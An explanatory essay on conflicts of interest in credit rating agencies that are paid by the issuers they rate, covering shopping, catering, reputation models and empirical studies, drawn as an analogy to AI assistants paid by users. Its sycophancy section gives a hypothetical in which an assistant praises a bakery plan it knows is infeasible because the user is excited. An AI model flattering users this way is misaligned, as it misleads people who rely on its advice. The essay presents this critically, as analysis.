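# Rating agencies paid by issuers, and what they teach about AI assistants paid by their users

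## Credit ratings, AI assistants and who pays for each

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers and their debts by how likely lenders are to be repaid. The three largest are Moody's, S&P and Fitch. For about fifty years, most of their income has come from the borrowers they grade, and economists have long asked whether this makes the grades too high. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude raise a related question, because the companies that build them earn money from users, and people often like to hear that they are right.

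### What a rating is

A company, city or government can borrow from many lenders at once by selling bonds, which are promises to pay interest for some years and then repay the sum borrowed. The seller is called the issuer. A credit rating is a grade that gives an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to keep its promise.

S&P, Fitch and most smaller agencies use a scale that runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and the C grades to D, which means default. Plus and minus signs divide most of these grades more finely. Each step is a notch, so a cut from A to A-minus lowers a bond by one notch. Moody's uses slightly different symbols for the same scale. The most important dividing line is just below BBB-minus, which is nine notches from the top. Bonds above the line count as "investment grade", and traders call those below it "speculative", or junk.

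A rating measures only the risk of not being repaid. It doesn't measure whether a bond is a good buy, since a risky bond at a low enough price can be a better purchase than a safe one. It is also an estimate of the odds, so a single default does not prove that the agency got the grade wrong. Showing that an agency is too generous takes many ratings and several years of results.

Agencies publish results on their own ratings. KBRA (2026), one of the smaller agencies, reported that more than 99.3% of the securities it first rated AAA still had that grade a year later. That is somewhat reassuring, but it measures stability rather than accuracy, and an agency that was slow to admit its mistakes would also have stable ratings.

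Investors use ratings mostly to save work. A pension fund may hold thousands of bonds and cannot study the accounts of every issuer, so its managers rely on ratings to screen out bonds and to judge how much interest to ask for. Funds also write ratings into their mandates, for instance by promising clients to hold only investment-grade debt. An issuer with a better rating can therefore borrow from more investors, and at lower interest rates.

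### Why a doubtful rating is still worth having

Ratings also matter because governments use them in regulation, a practice called regulatory reliance. The rules use ratings to determine what an institution may hold, or how much of its own money (its capital) it must keep in reserve against losses.

Suppose an insurer must keep $2 of capital for every $100 of A-rated bonds and $6 for every $100 of BB-rated bonds. (The figures are invented, but real rules have this shape.) If its manager privately thinks an A-rated bond deserves a BB, buying it still ties up $4 less capital per $100 than buying a bond rated BB, so the A rating is worth money to her even though she doesn't believe it.

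Rules of this kind date back to at least the 1930s. The Cato Institute (2002) reports that in 1936 American bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative, and that people at the time probably took this phrase to mean the manuals of Moody's, S&P and Fitch. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, tied the capital that brokers must hold to bond ratings. The SEC feared that firms would get round the rule by using unreliable agencies, so it created a category of officially recognised ones, called Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations, according to Financial History (2015). Ratings were still part of the rules in 2020, when the Federal Reserve set up a programme to buy corporate bonds during the pandemic. Its rules on which bonds it could buy referred to ratings from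 the major recognised agencies, according to the Progressive Policy Institute.

Institutional investors impose similar limits. CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programmes, according to the newsletter Open Banker. A smaller agency's rating would be of no use to a manager in those programmes, even if its analysis were better than that of all three.

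### From the investor's money to the issuer's

John Moody began selling ratings to investors in printed manuals in 1909, an arrangement known as investor-pays. In the early 1970s the large agencies began to charge issuers, the borrowers whose debt they rate, instead of investors, and made the ratings public. Most of the industry still uses this issuer-pays arrangement. By chance, the agencies did not all switch in the same year, which later let economists measure how the change affected ratings.

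Historians give several reasons for the switch, usually starting with photocopying. Once copies were cheap, one investor could buy a manual and copy it for friends, who paid the agency nothing. The Cato Institute's account treats this as the likely main cause. Photocopying explains why the agencies wanted to stop depending on readers for income, but it is a weaker explanation of why issuers were willing to pay instead.

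The usual explanation for why rating agencies began charging issuers is the 1970 bankruptcy of Penn Central, a giant railway company. The collapse of such a large borrower frightened bond buyers, so issuers that had once sold debt on their reputation alone now had a reason to pay an outsider to vouch for them.

Regulation also created demand for ratings. If banks may not buy bonds below a certain grade, an issuer that wants to sell to banks needs a rating, and the agencies that regulators recognise have something close to a captive market. But regulation can explain only part of the switch to issuer-pays, because the bank rule had stood for more than thirty years before the agencies began to charge issuers, and the SEC's capital rule came after the change had begun. Regulation probably made issuer-pays possible and later helped to entrench it, without triggering the switch. Copying and Penn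 Central fit the timing better.

Official recognition also kept competitors out. According to the Mercatus Center, the SEC recognised only four more firms in the 25 years after 1975, and mergers had reduced the total to the original three by the end of 2000. The SEC published no criteria for recognition, so a newcomer could not know how to qualify. Congress created a formal registration process in 2006, and more firms have registered since.

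The three old firms kept nearly all of the market anyway, with well over 90% of both outstanding ratings and industry revenue in 2012. Open Banker objects to the SEC measuring competition by the number of outstanding ratings. That measure does favor older firms, since a rating on a thirty-year bond can stay in the count for thirty years. But the three firms also dominated revenue, so the counting method alone doesn't explain their lead.

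The order among the firms varies by type of debt. *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q* (Bancroft, 2026) reports that Fitch, usually the smallest of the three, led all agencies in rating both mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities in the second quarter of 2026. Moody's and Morningstar DBRS, which is not one of the three, both gained share that quarter in mortgage securities without government backing.

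### How a pool of loans becomes a set of tranches

Those securities belong to structured finance, where the product being rated is built to order. A bank gathers, say, a thousand home loans worth $100 million in total and sells them to a separate company that has no other business. That company sells bonds to investors and pays the investors from the homeowners' monthly payments.

The bonds come in slices of different risk, called tranches. In a simple version there is a senior tranche of $80 million, a middle one of $15 million and a junior one of $5 million. Incoming money goes to the senior investors first, then to the middle, then to the junior. Losses travel in the opposite direction:

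| Loss on the whole pool | Junior ($5m) loses | Middle ($15m) loses | Senior ($80m) loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | $4m | nothing | nothing |
| $12m | $5m | $7m | nothing |
| $25m | $5m | $15m | $5m |

The senior investors lose money only if the pool loses more than 20% of its value, so an agency may grade their tranche AAA even if hardly any loan in the pool would deserve that grade alone. Whether the AAA grade is justified depends on how likely the loans are to fail together. A loss above 20% is close to impossible if homeowners default independently of one another, but not if house prices fall across the whole country at once.

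The agency estimates this with a model, and the bank sizes the tranches to suit the result. If the agency accepts a cushion of $17 million below the senior tranche instead of $20 million, the bank can sell another $3 million of bonds as AAA, at the lower interest rate that buyers of AAA bonds accept. A small change in the agency's judgement can therefore directly save its client money, and the client can see how much. An ordinary manufacturer can't restructure itself as freely to get the rating it wants.

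### How AI companies earn money

The large AI companies earn money from their assistants mainly through subscriptions, contracts with businesses and, more recently, advertising. Business customers may pay per employee with access, or by the amount of text the model reads and writes.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report. An annualised figure scales revenue from a recent period, perhaps one month, up to a full year. The figure had hardly changed in two months and was about 20% below what the company had expected. Actual revenue for the third quarter was about $10 billion, more than half of it from businesses, according to figures that *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as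 Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. In December 2026, OpenAI counted more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one subscriber for every twelve users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The 100 million includes subscriptions that businesses buy. OpenAI has not said how many, so the number of individuals who pay for themselves is smaller by an unknown amount.

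Advertising is still a small source of revenue. ChatGPT ads were running at an annualized rate of $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, according to the finance chief in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is about 4% to 6% of $50 billion.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), an account of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Nolan also reports that nearly half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of the total in the first nine months of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites Bloomberg's figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter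 alone.

These totals are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because the two companies count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as a cost, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the $70 billion figure that circulated in September came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's $50 billion by Anthropic's method.

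### Sycophancy

Researchers call an AI assistant's tendency to shift its answer or tone towards what the user already believes or wants to hear "sycophancy".

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to check her plan for a bakery, which assumes sales of 900 loaves a day from an oven that can bake 400. If she asks neutrally, the assistant points out the problem. If she adds that she has already handed in her notice and has never been so excited, the assistant calls the sales target ambitious but achievable, even though her feelings about the plan are no evidence that the oven can bake enough bread.

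An assistant is sycophantic when its answer changes with the user's wishes even though the facts have stayed the same. Agreeing with her is not sycophantic in itself, because users are often right, and neither is ordinary tact, as long as she still learns about the oven. The usual way of training assistants, which rewards answers that people rate highly, contributes to sycophancy.

### Payer, subject and reader

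Every paid judgement has a payer, a subject, and a reader who relies on it. When Moody's sold manuals, the investor was both payer and reader, and the borrower was the subject. Under the issuer-pays model, the borrower pays for a judgement of itself, and investors rely on it. The usual worry about ratings comes from this arrangement, because the borrower gains from a flattering grade while investors bear the loss if the grade is wrong.

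A woman who pays for her own subscription and asks about her own bakery has all three roles. Many users are in a different position, because an employer or advertisers pay for them, or nobody does, but she is the plainest case of a user buying advice for herself. Her case is also a puzzle. If the trouble with ratings comes from separating the payer from the reader, she ought to be safe. She pays for the answer, relies on it, and will lose her savings if it is wrong, so she has good reason to want the truth about her bakery. A company that wants to keep her as a customer also has good reason to provide it.

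But the user is also the subject of the assistant's assessment, and may enjoy praise for her plan as much as any issuer enjoys an AAA rating. She may prefer agreement to accuracy, or she may want accuracy but be unable to tell, when she reads the answer, that it falls short. Better information about the assistant would help her much more if she wants accuracy than if she is paying for praise.

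## How fees can bias a rating: shopping, catering and reputation

An issuer wants a high grade and pays the agency that awards it. Economists have described several ways this could lead to rating inflation, where ratings are more favourable than the agencies' information about the risk of loss warrants. In rating shopping, an issuer collects several honest opinions and publishes only the best. In rating catering, an agency loosens its judgement to win or keep a client. Where regulations reward high grades, investors may also want a rating that overstates a bond's safety. The distinction matters because making every agency honest would end catering but not shopping.

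### Shopping: the best of several honest opinions

Suppose three agencies assess a bond that deserves exactly an A. All three are honest, and their mistakes are as likely to be too strict as too generous. They arrive at A-minus, A and A-plus, so on average they are right. But an issuer typically pays an agency only if the rating goes public. The issuer can hear all three ratings, pay for the A-plus and leave the others unpublished, so investors see a rating that is too high even though no agency lied.

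In a 2008 newspaper interview, Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's rating business, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" (quoted in Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010, *The Credit Ratings Game*). He added that the market does not know which agencies have looked at a deal without getting the job.

The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Assume that the agencies' errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation s, a measure of how large a typical error is. The better of two opinions equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is right on average, so the whole bias is half the gap. For two normal errors the gap averages about 1.13s, which makes the better opinion too high by about 0.56s. The best of three is too high by about 0.85s. In notches:

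| Standard deviation of one opinion's error | Better of two is too high by | Best of three is too high by |
|---|---|---|
| half a notch | 0.3 notches | 0.4 notches |
| one notch | 0.6 notches | 0.8 notches |
| three notches | 1.7 notches | 2.5 notches |

The bottom row is the important one for structured finance. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the financial crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp, who published a theory of shopping in 2009, asked why the bias took thirty years to appear if the payment system was at fault. They argue that assets became more complex. An issuer gains little by asking several agencies when they nearly agree, but opinions vary more when an asset is hard to assess, so the most generous one is further from the truth even though no agency has become less honest. This also gives issuers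 some reason to prefer products that agencies find hard to agree on.

The calculation assumes that the agencies' errors are independent, but they may not be. Agencies that use the same data and similar models will often make the same mistake. If the correlation between two agencies' errors is 0.75, the bias from picking the better opinion is half as large as in the table. But a shared mistake, such as underestimating how likely home loans are to default together, could still make every rating too high without any shopping or catering. Honest error of this kind is the main alternative to this section's theories of what went wrong before 2008.

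### Opinions that nobody sees

A reader who knew that an issuer had picked the best of three opinions could subtract 0.85s, but she usually doesn't know how many opinions the issuer sought. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, study this problem with investors who are fully rational and understand that issuers may shop for ratings.

If these investors know which agencies have rated a bond, hiding a rating doesn't help the issuer. They treat the missing rating as bad news, so the issuer does better to publish a mediocre grade than to let them assume a worse one. But if issuers contact agencies in secret, investors can't tell whether a rating is missing. A bond with one published rating may come from an issuer that asked one agency, or from one that asked three and published only the highest rating. If half of issuers do each, the average bias is about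 0.42s. An investor who subtracts 0.42s from every such rating is too harsh on the issuers that asked once and too lenient on those that shopped.

Prices in such a market can be right on average but wrong for individual borrowers. Sangiorgi and Spatt find that investors allow for the bias, but that ratings become a noisier guide to a project's value, and some money goes to the wrong projects. In their later survey, *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* (2017), they conclude that the bias would disappear if issuers or agencies had to disclose every indicative rating, the provisional grade an agency shows an issuer in private.

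In structured finance the issuer can also change the product. Bolton and colleagues extend their model to a bank that receives a bad grade, divides the pool into tranches and asks for a new rating. The bank enlarges the cushion below the senior tranche until the risk of default is just low enough for a good grade. They conclude that this activity is pure waste, whose only purpose is to deceive investors who trust ratings. That seems too strong, because the assumptions in this part of the model nearly guarantee it. Every investor takes ratings at face value, and nobody has a sound reason to want a safer tranche. The prediction that tranches will only just qualify for their grade is more useful, since it does not depend on whether tranching is wasteful.

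### Catering against reputation

When accused of inflating their clients' ratings, agencies usually reply that issuers buy ratings only because investors believe them, so an agency would be foolish to damage its reputation for one fee. Bolton and colleagues built their model to find out when this argument holds.

In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good, meaning it never defaults, or bad, meaning it defaults with a known probability. The agency posts its fee, then receives a private signal of the investment's quality that is right more often than not. It proposes a "good" or "bad" rating, which the issuer sees before deciding whether to buy it. No issuer buys a bad rating, because publishing it would only lower the investment's price, so the agency earns no immediate fee by proposing one.

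In the model, an agency's only incentive to rate honestly is to protect its future profit. If an investment defaults, investors can tell whether the agency rated it good despite its own evidence to the contrary. If it did, they ignore its ratings from then on, and it loses all its later profit. This assumption makes the agencies' defence, that reputation keeps them honest, look stronger than it is, and the paper calls it "somewhat extreme". In reality, a default is weak evidence of what the analysts believed when they chose the grade.

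Now take an agency with a bad signal in its hands. If it tells the truth, it gives up the fee and keeps its future profit. If it proposes a good rating, it collects the fee and keeps its future profit unless a default exposes it. It therefore inflates the rating when

fee > chance of exposure × future profit.

If an agency can earn a $1 million fee by inflating a rating but would lose $20 million in future profit if exposed, its expected loss equals the fee when the chance of exposure is 5%. At 10%, the expected loss is $2 million, so the agency stays honest. At 4%, it is only $800,000, so the agency expects to gain $200,000 by inflating the rating.

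The chance of exposure is the chance that the bad signal is correct multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. If signals are right 80% of the time and bad investments default 12.5% of the time, the chance of exposure is 10%. If the default rate drops to 5%, the chance of exposure drops to 4%. An agency can therefore go from honest to dishonest because the economy has improved, even if its managers and fee stay the same.

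A more accurate rating model can either strengthen or weaken an agency's incentive to lie. It makes a lie more likely to be exposed, but it also makes a good rating more believable, so the issuer will pay more for one.

### Why naive readers matter

An issuer will pay for an inflated rating only if it leads somebody to pay more for the bond, so the $1 million ultimately comes from investors. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into a sophisticated group, who understand the agency's incentives, and a "trusting" group, who naively take the rating at face value. If an agency calls everything good, its ratings carry no information and sophisticated investors ignore them, so all of the profit from inflation comes from the trusting group.

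A simplified example with invented figures shows how much the number of naive investors matters. An issuer faces 500 investors. With no rating, it can sell each of them one unit at $10,000, for a total of $5 million. With a good rating, it can raise the price to $12,000 and sell two units to each naive investor, but the sophisticated investors refuse to buy at that price. If 250 investors are naive, the issuer takes in $6 million, so the rating is worth up to $1 million to it. If 225 are naive, the rating is worth only $400,000, and the 4% chance of exposure from the earlier example is now enough to deter the agency from inflating it. If 208 or fewer are naive, an inflated rating is worth nothing to the issuer.

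Bolton and colleagues suggest that naive readers may be pension fund managers whose pay depends only slightly on the fund's returns, so that careful checking isn't worth the trouble. As evidence that such readers exist, they cite Manuel Adelino's work on mortgage-backed securities. The initial interest rates on tranches graded below AAA helped to predict which would do badly later, so their buyers evidently knew something beyond the rating. The rates on AAA tranches didn't help to predict this. That fits buyers who relied on the grade alone, but we can't tell from it whether they believed the grade or didn't much care.

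Ahmed (2014), in *Competition in lending and credit ratings*, criticises this literature for relying on naive investors, since rational ones would discount a rating that they expected to be biased. In his model, strong borrowers can go to a bank, which can examine them directly, instead of selling bonds. If ratings don't distinguish strong borrowers from weak ones, the agency loses its best customers. This threat pushes the agency towards informative ratings, and Ahmed concludes that issuer-pays works better than the investor-pays alternatives. But he assumes that the agency values its reputation enough to report truthfully, which is the point in dispute, so his model is better read as an account of how much information an honest agency will choose to gather.

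Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, find a different benefit of having the rated firm pay. In their model, ratings paid for by investors reveal as much as possible about a firm's underlying condition, because that helps investors trade at a profit. Ratings paid for by the firm also reflect how hard its insiders are working, and because ratings move market prices, this gives insiders more reason to work hard. The argument concerns what a rating should measure and leaves open whether ratings paid for by the firm would be too high.

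### Booms, complex products and large clients

In a boom, several parts of the inequality change in ways that favor lying. Defaults become rare, so a lie is less likely to be discovered. Investors check less because checking seldom turns up anything, and the number of naive readers grows. More deals also mean more fees. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro add the job market for analysts to the factors that change with the economy. Good analysts presumably cost an agency more when banks are hiring too.

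An agency has less reason to protect its reputation when it expects smaller future profits. At the start of a boom it can expect years of large profits, so it has more to lose than it does near the end. If the future profit in the example shrinks from $20 million to $8 million, even a 10% chance of exposure has an expected cost of only $800,000, which is no longer enough to stop the agency from inflating the rating. Bolton and colleagues get the same result from a two-period version of their model. In the last period the agency always inflates because it has no future profits to protect. In the first it inflates if later profits matter less to it than present ones. The theory therefore predicts that ratings will be worst late in a boom.

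Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) find in *Rating the raters* that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is too lax at least some of the time, and it always inflates ratings when its reputation is good enough.

That last result arises because an agency can build up trust through years of accurate ratings and then collect fees for inflated ones while investors still believe it. The most respected agency may therefore not be the safest, though one would expect it to be. The model fits the period from 2002 to 2006, when Moody's profits tripled as structured finance grew.

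An agency is under more pressure to inflate ratings when a few clients supply most of its business. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample of subprime mortgage deals in which 12 arrangers, the banks that put such deals together, supplied 80% of the business. Suppose one of these banks brings an agency five deals, each worth $1 million in fees, and would take them all elsewhere after one disappointing rating. Inflating that rating then protects $5 million in fees. If exposure would cost the agency $20 million in future profit, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 25% to keep the agency honest.

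An agency in this position would like investors to think it tough and issuers to think it lenient, which Sangiorgi and Spatt's survey treats as a separate problem. It can have both reputations if the two groups see different things, for example if issuers learn from private negotiations how flexible the agency is and investors see only the final grades.

### Why more competition can make ratings worse

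Competition between rating agencies may not improve ratings the way it usually improves a product, because the customer choosing the agency is the issuer. Bolton and colleagues find that a market with two honest agencies is less efficient than a market with one.

Shopping can bias published ratings even when every agency is honest. If each agency's signal is right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of getting a good rating from a single agency. The chance that at least one agency approves it rises to 36% with two independent agencies and 49% with three. Each new agency adds real information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating, and the issuer decides which ratings the public sees. If issuers had to buy and publish every rating, the extra opinions would help investors instead.

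The same paper finds that two honest agencies are better than one that inflates, so a lot depends on whether competition makes agencies more or less honest. Sangiorgi and Spatt's survey describes effects in both directions. Competition disciplines an agency because it has to worry about looking worse than its rivals. But competition also lowers fees, and an agency that expects to earn less in the future has less to lose if it damages its reputation.

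This can go wrong for the agency in the earlier example, which had a $1 million fee, $20 million of future profit and a 10% chance of exposure if it lied. If a new rival pushes its fee down to $700,000 and its future profit down to $10 million, lying costs it $1 million on average, which is more than the fee, so it remains honest. If its future profit falls to $6 million instead, lying costs only $600,000 on average, which is less than the fee, so it starts to inflate ratings. We can't tell from theory alone which case is more common.

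### When readers want the high grade

Regulations that reward high ratings can lead to inflated ratings even when readers aren't naive. The insurer in the earlier example must hold $4 less capital for every $100 of A-rated bonds than for every $100 of BB-rated ones. If capital costs it 10% a year, the better grade saves it 40 cents per $100 each year, or $400,000 on $100 million of bonds. To get that saving, its manager will accept a somewhat lower interest rate, even on a bond whose grade she doubts. The issuer gains from the lower rate and can pay part of that gain to the agency.

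*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models this with investors who are not fooled. In the model, regulation that favours highly rated bonds always increases their number. It can make ratings more or less informative, unless the advantage it gives those bonds is large. The agency then earns more by helping investors get around the regulation than by finding out which borrowers are sound, so it inflates its ratings.

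Reputation offers little protection in this case. In the catering model, investors punish an agency for deceiving them, but an insurer that bought the bond for its capital treatment got what it wanted and has little reason to punish the agency. The risk falls on the insurer's policyholders, who did not choose the bond and probably never saw the rating. An agency that inflates ratings for such buyers therefore mainly risks being punished by the regulator.

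Stricter standards may not help either. *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance* (Josephson and Shapiro, 2015) models an agency that both designs and rates securities, some of them for investors who may buy only securities above a minimum quality. In the model, raising that minimum increases rating inflation, plausibly because fewer securities truly meet it while the same investors still need them. Rating inflation decreases when the underlying loans are better.

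### What data could contradict

*Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) points out that shopping is hard to observe directly, because researchers cannot see the ratings that issuers asked for and then dropped. If issuers shop for ratings, bonds with one published rating should do worse than bonds with the same grade from several agencies, and the difference should be largest for complex products. Shopping should matter little for corporate bonds, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly every issue that has a rating. If their grades are too high there too, shopping can't be the main reason.

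The catering theory predicts that an agency that starts charging issuers will become more generous than one that still charges investors, and that large clients will get better treatment than small ones with the same finances. If neither happens, the theory is doubtful. An early test by Covitz and Harrison, described by Bae and colleagues, found evidence against it. They reasoned that if agencies delayed downgrades to please large issuers, bond prices would fall well before the downgrade came. In about 2,000 rating changes between 1997 and 2002, investors anticipated the downgrades of large issuers less than those of others.

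The reputation models also predict that ratings should be least accurate late in a boom and for products that bring in much of an agency's income. Inaccurate ratings at the end of a boom are weak evidence of bias on their own, because honest error would produce them too. A rating model fitted to years of rising house prices, for example, will fail when prices fall. Honest error would not explain higher grades for more valuable clients in the same year and for the same kind of product.

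If regulation is the cause, inflated grades should cluster just above regulatory cutoffs, such as the one below BBB-minus. Interest rates can help show whether buyers were fooled. Naive buyers will accept the same rate on two bonds with the same grade even if one is riskier. Buyers who want the grade for its legal effect will also buy the riskier bond, but only at a higher rate. If a regulator stops tying capital requirements to ratings, this extra demand for high grades should disappear, so any inflation that remains must have another cause.

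## Evidence that issuers who paid got higher ratings

Rating agencies downgraded AAA securities more than 11,000 times in 2007 and 2008, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009). The original grades were clearly too high, but the downgrades alone don't show why. To test whether payment was the cause, researchers have to compare ratings that differ in who paid, or how much, and in as little else as possible. The best comparisons use two agencies' ratings of the same borrower, or one agency's treatment of the same borrower at different times.

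### When S&P began to charge issuers

Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. In the years between, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this overlap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

Before S&P switched to charging issuers, Moody's grade for a bond was typically higher than S&P's grade for the same bond. Afterward, S&P's grades rose until the difference disappeared. Neither a stronger economy nor new regulations can easily explain this, since either would have affected both agencies.

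The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its grades only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had simply relaxed its standards that year, the other bonds' grades should have risen too.

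An important weakness of the study is that Moody's was already charging issuers throughout the period, so the comparison shows that S&P's ratings moved to Moody's level but not which level was right. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) argues that the higher ratings were better informed. A paying issuer has more reason to share private information with the agency, and an agency that knows more may have good grounds for a higher rating.

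Bonsall found that when issuer-paid agencies gave more optimistic ratings, the companies later earned higher profits. When these agencies' ratings differed from those of investor-paid agencies, bond dealers also tended to leave a smaller gap between their buying and selling prices, which usually means they worry less about trading with someone better informed. Agencies' default predictions also became more accurate and timely after they began charging issuers, compared with those of agencies that still charged investors.

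Both sides could be partly right. Suppose S&P raised its grades on 20 of 100 bonds, 12 because it had learned something good about the company and 8 to please the client. On average the 20 companies would do better than S&P had expected, as Bonsall found, but 8 of the grades would be too high. Bonsall's result on defaults is harder to reconcile with a lot of inflation, because an agency that raised grades mainly to please clients should have become worse at predicting defaults. The switch to issuer-pays very probably raised S&P's ratings, but we don't know how much of the rise was unwarranted.

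### What India's fee disclosures revealed

Researchers can seldom see how much an issuer paid an agency, but a 2010 change in the law made agencies in India disclose it. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to study what agencies earn from issuers for services other than ratings, such as advising a company on managing risk or telling it how a planned merger would affect its rating.

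Many Indian companies have ratings from several agencies, so Baghai and Becker could compare the grades a company received in the same year from an agency that sold it consulting and one that didn't. The company's finances therefore can't explain any difference between the grades. Agencies rated their consulting clients 0.3 notches higher on average, and the gap grew with the amount the client paid. It was particularly large near important cutoffs such as BBB-minus.

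They then checked defaults. The agencies' consulting clients defaulted more often within a year than other companies with the same grade, and the more they had paid, the higher their default rate was. This helps answer the objection that Bonsall raised about the 1970s, because if agencies had rated these clients higher from knowing them better, the clients should have defaulted no more often than the other companies.

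Another possible explanation is that a company might give its consulting work to whichever agency already thinks well of it. If agencies had overrated such companies by honest mistake, those companies would also default more often than their grades implied. The link between fees and ratings also holds with a one-year lag, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

India may also differ from larger markets, although S&P, Moody's and Fitch own majority stakes in the leading Indian agencies. Baghai and Becker think their estimate is probably too low, because agencies that have to publish their fees may be more careful.

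Their result concerns consulting fees, and the evidence on fees for the ratings themselves is more mixed. Baghai and Becker cite a small study of American bonds by Butler and Cornaggia, which found no statistical relation between fee and grade but had a wide margin of error. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2023), in *Rating Agency Fees*, did find a relation for American municipal bonds, which cities and other public bodies sell. After allowing for how difficult each bond was to analyse, they found that agencies were more likely to later downgrade ratings that had cost more than expected, and more likely to upgrade those that had cost less.

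Slides from Pennsylvania State University (2019) suggested that fees and municipal ratings were linked because the agencies were doing extra work on bonds that had previously carried insurance. Extra work would justify a higher fee, but it should also have produced ratings that needed less correction, so the later downgrades count against this explanation.

### When a downgrade costs the client money

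Some bank loans have an interest rate that depends on the borrower's credit rating. The Walt Disney Company arranged one in 2005 that let it borrow up to $2.25 billion. A downgrade from A-plus to A would have cost Disney nothing, while a further cut to A-minus would have raised its interest rate by 0.01 percentage points, costing it up to $225,000 a year. An agency that considered only credit risk would ignore this difference in cost.

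In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana found that rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost the borrower more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower. That is a reduction of 26%, so the usual chance must be about 2.6% a quarter. Agencies also took longer to downgrade borrowers that would have to pay more as a result.

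Companies with good prospects might be more willing to accept loans like these, and they would suffer fewer downgrades anyway. Herpfer and Maturana deal with this by following the same borrower, and often the same loan, over time. They also found that the companies with the most to lose from a downgrade did not perform better than the others later on. Finally, they looked at a sharp fall in commodity prices, which did publicly known harm to some of the borrowers. Agencies were still reluctant to make costly downgrades, so the pattern is unlikely to be explained by borrowers hiding bad news.

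An agency might hesitate to downgrade a struggling company for reasons unrelated to its fee. A downgrade that raises the company's interest bill makes its position worse, and an analyst paid by investors might be reluctant to do that too. The best evidence against this explanation is that agencies were especially lenient with the clients that were potentially most profitable. They were also more lenient when their own rating set the interest rate. A comparison with how an investor-paid agency treated the same borrowers would be even more convincing.

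The pattern stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016, through the financial crisis, and Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that it weakened after the agencies' court settlements with the US government. The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem, since they charged a spread over the benchmark interest rate that was about 6% higher when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They were also more likely to sell such loans, and the investors who bought them asked for much less compensation. This resembles the division between sophisticated and trusting investors in the model by Bolton and colleagues.

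### Did competition from Fitch lower standards?

Fitch provided less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997, and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006 in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, road, water and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how S&P and Moody's responded to this competition.

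They found that both gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch gained ground. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, S&P's company ratings averaged 0.19 notches higher, equivalent to a one-notch increase for about one company in five. After they allowed for each company's finances and permanent characteristics, the effect shrank to about one company in nine and the statistical evidence for it weakened. The effect was larger for companies with heavy debts, which have more to gain from a good rating.

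The ratings also became less informative. In one version of the calculation, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Bond yields, the returns that investors demand, also followed the ratings of S&P and Moody's less closely.

Ratings shopping doesn't explain this well. S&P and Moody's rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so issuers hardly ever dropped one of them for Fitch. Accounting figures such as profits and debts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch's share was high as where it was low, which suggests companies there had not become harder to assess.

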